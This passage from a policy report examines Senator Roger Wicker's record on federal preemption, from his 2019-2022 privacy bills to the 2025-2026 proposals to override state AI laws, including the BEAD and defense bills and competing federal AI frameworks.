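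NTIA could have argued that "this section" refers to the BEAD statute, so the override would not reach conditions that rest on other federal laws. It could also have noted that the bill would let NTIA approve additional uses and require it to issue guidance on the new program. And the bill does not expressly forbid the AI condition, which Congress could have done in one sentence. A state that lost its money would have had a good case under this text, but the text would not have settled the dispute.

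INCOMPAS, Chip Pickering's trade association, took the opposite view and called the bill "consistent with the administration's AI executive order". That fits the bill's stated aims, which include building networks for AI and competing with China, but not its funding rules, which would give states with strict AI laws money on the same terms as any other state.

In *Wicker, Capito Introduce the SUCCESS for BEAD Act* (2025), an announcement from his office, Wicker said, "Local leaders know best how to utilize these funds." He was talking about broadband projects, and the announcement does not mention the order or state AI laws. It attributes the bill's timing to NTIA's ongoing approval of the states' construction plans, which would leave many states with large balances. Broadband Breakfast's *Broadband Industry Likes New Non-Deployment Bill* reported that Wicker and Capito were among the first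 Republicans to say publicly that they wanted their states to keep their full allocations, and that the order could complicate their plan.

Mississippi had a lot of money at stake. The plan NTIA approved on February 9, 2026 spends $508 million of the state's $1.2 billion on connecting 93,283 homes, according to *Wicker Celebrates BEAD Deployment Plan Approval* (2026), from Senator Wicker's office. That leaves nearly $700 million. The state had few AI laws that anyone could call onerous, so the order posed little immediate danger to the money. The risk would grow if the legislature acted on stronger recommendations from its AI task force.

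### The defense bill for fiscal year 2027

There is no sign of a comparable push to add preemption to the next year's defense bill. The full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each approved a version by October 15, 2026, according to Cooper and Burke (2026) in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*. Basumallik and colleagues wrote that the AI provisions in the committee drafts dealt with autonomous weapons, military purchasing and the capabilities of adversaries. The AI measure that attracted attention was an unrelated, narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies, which senators had secured earlier in the year, according to Gold (2026) in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*.

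The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, supported a moratorium in December 2025, potentially through the defense bill, according to S&P Global (2025). In its *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), sent to Wicker and the other three negotiators in October 2026, the Chamber singled out for support provisions on matters such as weapons buying, cybersecurity and retail theft, but none on state AI laws.

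The 2025 proposal surfaced only in the final weeks of negotiations, so the absence of preemption from the early drafts would not rule out another late attempt. But on November 29, 2026, Broadband Breakfast listed the past year's main efforts to override state AI laws as the executive order, a White House framework and the FTC's proposed statement, and did not mention the defense bill.

Wicker did not mention preempting state AI laws in his known statements on the 2027 bill either. When Democrats blocked the bill in July 2026, he listed provisions to keep the country "ahead of China on chips and artificial intelligence" among the amendments at risk.

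## Wicker's views on a single federal standard

Wicker has made no known public statement, in 2025 or 2026, on whether one set of federal rules should replace state AI laws. It was Trump who called for "one Federal Standard" and Cruz who warned of a "patchwork". Wicker did say in 2025 how heavily government should regulate AI. The closest thing to a position on replacing state AI laws is his record from 2019 to 2022, when he repeatedly tried to replace state privacy laws with a national one.

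### The May 2025 column and the chip rule

Wicker's fullest statement on AI regulation in 2025 was *Wicker Helping Maintain America's AI Edge* (2025), a column for constituents dated May 19, three days before the House passed the moratorium. He wrote that any government regulation of AI "must begin with a 'light touch'" so that innovators could experiment and compete. He said Washington had taken this approach to the internet, which then developed in the United States.

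Wicker's main concern was China. He warned that "if we do not win the AI race, China will", and that this would directly affect national security. But he supported some regulation, and praised the Take It Down Act, a new federal law that he said punishes people who use AI to create certain pornographic deepfakes. He also agreed with Pope Leo XIV that the stakes for human dignity and work were high.

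Wicker did not mention state laws or preemption. The moratorium was already public, since the House Energy and Commerce Committee had approved it on May 13, according to Cantwell's *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws*.

Favoring a "light touch" on AI regulation doesn't determine whether someone supports a single federal standard. A person who favors it might want to block state laws because fifty different sets would be a heavy burden, or might want the federal government to stay out and see no need for a federal standard. The comparison with the internet doesn't settle the question, because Congress barred some state internet taxes in 1998 but never passed a general privacy law, and California eventually wrote its own.

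A month before the column, Wicker had joined a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick against the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which limited exports of advanced chips. The rule sorted countries into three tiers and gave only 18 of them relatively free access to American technology. *Wicker, Colleagues Send Letter Calling for Reform to Biden AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), from Wicker's office, reprints the letter, in which the senators argued that buyers in the middle tier would turn to cheap Chinese substitutes. They asked Lutnick to withdraw the rule and propose an alternative, so they accepted that there should be a rule but thought this one was too restrictive. The letter doesn't show Wicker's view on preemption, because states have no authority over chip exports.

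Wicker said little more about AI regulation in early 2026. In *Wicker Looks Forward to 2026* (2026), he named defense and Mississippi's growth as his priorities. His office's *Weekly Report* page lists ten columns from January 6 to March 10, on subjects such as Iran and screening newborns for muscular dystrophy, and none of the titles mentions AI. On March 19 he introduced a bipartisan bill to create a task force on AI speech-to-text tools in federal courts, according to Senator Welch's office's *Wicker, Welch, Hageman Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Examine Use of AI* (2026). The bill does not concern state regulation.

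### Wicker's privacy bills

Wicker was much more forthcoming about data privacy. As chairman of the Commerce Committee, he circulated a draft law on November 29, 2019, about a month before California's privacy act took effect. Under his *United States Consumer Data Privacy Act of 2019*, no state could "adopt, maintain, enforce, or continue in effect any law" related to the data privacy or security of the companies it covered. The draft exempted only state laws requiring companies to tell consumers about data breaches. Bloomberg Law's *Federal Privacy Law Would Override States Under Draft Plan* (2019) pointed out that companies such as Google could use it to sidestep a growing number of state privacy laws.

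In exchange, the draft gave people federal rights to see, correct, delete and transfer their data. Companies would have needed express consent to process sensitive information such as health records, precise location or faceprints. The FTC and state attorneys general would have enforced these rules. The whole act, including preemption, was to take effect two years after it became law, so state laws would have stayed in force until then.

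Wicker's draft privacy bill did not let individuals sue. Hunton Privacy Blog's *Senator Wicker Circulates Draft Privacy Bill* (2019) reported that he was willing to consider a narrow right to do so. In a Bloomberg Law interview, he suggested "injunctive relief, or something like that", meaning court orders to stop a practice.

Cantwell, already the committee's senior Democrat, had a rival bill. The law firm Wiley's *Congress Accelerates Year End Privacy Efforts With Remarkable Agreement* found that the two bills had largely the same structure but differed on preemption and private lawsuits. Cantwell's bill expressly preserved several kinds of state law, including consumer protection law. She and Wicker therefore disagreed about preemption more than five years before both voted to remove the AI moratorium.

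In 2020 Wicker turned his draft into the SAFE DATA Act. His cosponsors were John Thune, Deb Fischer of Nebraska and Marsha Blackburn, according to PubKGroup's *Senate Commerce Republicans Introduce Comprehensive Privacy Bill*. The new bill added limits on social media algorithms and $100 million for the FTC.

Wicker and Blackburn introduced the bill again in July 2021. The preemption clause in the *Setting an American Framework to Ensure Data Access, Transparency, and Accountability Act* (2021) is almost word for word the same as the 2019 clause, and again exempts only breach-notification laws. The consumer rights and the enforcers are also much the same. Companies could comply by following a voluntary industry standard that the FTC had approved, a provision in keeping with the "light touch" Wicker later recommended for AI.

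Wicker said the federal data privacy legislation was meant to give consumers across the country "the same strong protections" while leaving room for innovation and competition, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Wicker, Blackburn Introduce Federal Data Privacy Legislation*. At a hearing later that year, he insisted that Congress, not the FTC, should write the national law. He also said private lawsuits often end up "benefiting trial lawyers rather than consumers", according to the committee's *Wicker Urges Congress to Pass Federal Data Privacy Legislation*.

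In 2022, Wicker released a compromise draft of the American Data Privacy and Protection Act with two House leaders, Democrat Frank Pallone and Republican Cathy McMorris Rodgers. In a joint statement, printed in the Senate Commerce Committee's *House and Senate Leaders Release Bipartisan Discussion Draft*, they promised "a uniform, national data privacy framework".

The draft overrode state laws on the subjects it covered but had many more exceptions than Wicker's own bills. It kept state breach-notification laws, general consumer protection laws and Illinois's law on biometric data. It also limited how much data companies could collect, let people turn off targeted advertising and protected them against discriminatory uses of their data. The FTC and state attorneys general would have enforced it, and individuals could have sued after a delay of several years. To get a national law, Wicker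 accepted more state law and more private lawsuits than he wanted.

Congress passed none of these bills, but Republicans have kept to the same design. The SECURE Data Act, a 2026 House bill, would also preempt state privacy laws and leave enforcement to the FTC and state attorneys general, according to the National Law Review.

### Privacy preemption compared with the AI moratorium

Suppose a state required companies to get a person's consent before using AI to identify their face. The House moratorium would probably have stopped the state from enforcing that rule for ten years, without replacing it with a federal consent requirement. Wicker's 2019 draft would also have overridden the state's rule, but companies would still have needed consent under federal law because the draft treated faceprints as sensitive data. The state's attorney general could have sued companies that ignored the federal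 requirement.

Jonathan Skrmetti, Tennessee's attorney general, called the moratorium a "10-year lockout of anybody with enforcement authority" in NPR's *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI*. Wicker's bills, by contrast, would have replaced state privacy statutes with a federal one that state attorneys general could enforce.

In other respects, the privacy bills would have restricted states more than the moratorium. They had no expiry date, whereas the moratorium would have ended after ten years. They also would have barred states from adopting or keeping privacy laws, while the moratorium would only have stopped states from enforcing AI laws.

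### How well the privacy record predicts his view on AI

Wicker's reasons for a national privacy law apply readily to AI. In 2021 he said that going without one risked "undermining our national security and technological leadership abroad", and he made a similar point in writing about AI and China in 2025. Because he accepted sweeping preemption for privacy while holding those worries, he might well accept it for AI.

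Wicker's privacy bills could also have preempted some state AI laws. The 2019 and 2021 texts both defined an "algorithm" to include AI techniques that use personal data to make decisions, and both had a section on algorithmic bias. Their preemption clauses covered companies' data privacy and "associated activities". A court could have read that phrase to override a state law on, for example, the use of personal data in automated lending decisions.

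The records of Wicker's cosponsors suggest that support for the SAFE DATA Act is limited evidence of a senator's position on AI preemption. Blackburn cosponsored both versions of the bill, which combined near-total preemption of state privacy law with federal protections, but later led the fight against the AI moratorium, which lacked such protections. Thune, another sponsor of the 2020 version, was lukewarm about adding preemption to the defense bill in 2025.

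Wicker wrote the privacy bills as the senior Republican on the committee responsible for privacy, when producing a national law was part of his job. By 2025 he chaired the Armed Services Committee, and Cruz led on AI. That change may explain why Wicker said almost nothing about AI preemption after issuing many statements on privacy preemption. He may also have had doubts that he preferred not to voice against his own president.

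Wicker's record on privacy legislation makes it likely that he would be open to a federal AI law that replaced state rules with national ones and provided for enforcement. It's a poor guide to his view of the moratorium, which included neither national rules nor enforcement. The 2022 compromise suggests that, if he did want a national AI law, he would bargain over which state laws survived.

In 2021, when a Democratic administration was in office, Wicker objected to the FTC making national privacy policy in place of Congress. The same objection would apply to the policy statement on state AI laws that the FTC proposed in July 2026 under Trump's executive order, but he is not known to have raised it.

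### Federal AI frameworks since December 2025

The defeats of 2025 led supporters of preemption to turn to proposals that included federal rules. Blackburn was among the first, publishing a summary of her TRUMP AMERICA AI Act on December 19, eight days after Trump signed his executive order. She said the bill would create "one federal rulebook for AI". According to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026), she later released the first legislative text for such a framework.

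*Blackburn Unveils National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from Senator Blackburn's office, describes a plan that would give AI developers a legal duty to prevent foreseeable harm to users. High-risk systems would undergo audits for bias, including political bias, and certain companies would report AI-related layoffs every quarter. People could sue companies that trained AI on their personal or copyrighted data without consent. Despite talk of a single rulebook, Reed Smith classed her bill as a floor, meaning that states could set stricter rules.

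The White House published its own framework on March 20, 2026. In the four-page document, it asked Congress for broad preemption and opposed both a new regulator and "open-ended liability" for AI companies, as Mollenkamp reported in *White House AI framework calls for preemption of state laws*. It also called for measures on children's safety, energy costs and copyright.

The framework would override state laws that impose "undue burdens" but preserve some state authority, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. The scope of preemption would depend on how Congress defined an undue burden, which the framework left largely open. The framework also conflicted with Blackburn's plan because it would not require licenses for training data, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026).

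Some critics of the framework supported a national standard but thought this one lacked substance. Riki Parikh of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, told NPR that a federal standard would be better than a 50-state patchwork, but that the White House plan "does not earn the right" to replace what states had done. Skrmetti, who had found the moratorium frightening, considered the framework a step forward.

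The most detailed proposal was the House's Obernolte-Trahan draft, the 269-page Great American AI Act. It would preempt state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not laws on how people use or deploy them. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the draft would override a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" California, New York and Illinois safety laws for advanced models, and that state attorneys general could still enforce the federal version.

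In place of those laws, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk, which the draft defines as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the draft would turn the current minimum standards into a maximum and stop states from responding to new harms.

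This draft has the most in common with Wicker's privacy bills, because it pairs preemption with federal duties and gives state attorneys general a role, but it is narrower than those bills and it expires. The White House framework is closer in approach to his "light touch" column. Blackburn's plan would probably be the hardest for him to accept as written because he dislikes private lawsuits, although he has worked with her on preemption before.

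In the Senate, Thune and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, had been negotiating a separate bill with Cruz's involvement but had not released it by mid-September, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Cantwell was not part of those talks and opposed preempting the states if the federal standard was weak. She proposed a framework for advanced AI that autumn. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, responded in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell’s Frontier AI Framework* that a federal law would help only if it was "unifying" and "preemptive".

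Others doubted that the states were causing the problems that supporters of preemption described. Fortune's opinion article *Congress needs an AI framework now* (2026) argued that states such as California were increasingly setting national standards in practice, and that the dispute over preemption was hindering federal rules. The dispute continued on December 2, 2026, when a Utah legislator, a technology lobbyist and a privacy advocate took different sides at an event covered by Keith (2026) in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

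Wicker has taken no known public position on any of these proposals. That could change if the Thune-Klobuchar bill advances. Cruz said in September that the Commerce Committee was working toward a possible markup of AI legislation, and Wicker, a committee member, would have a vote.
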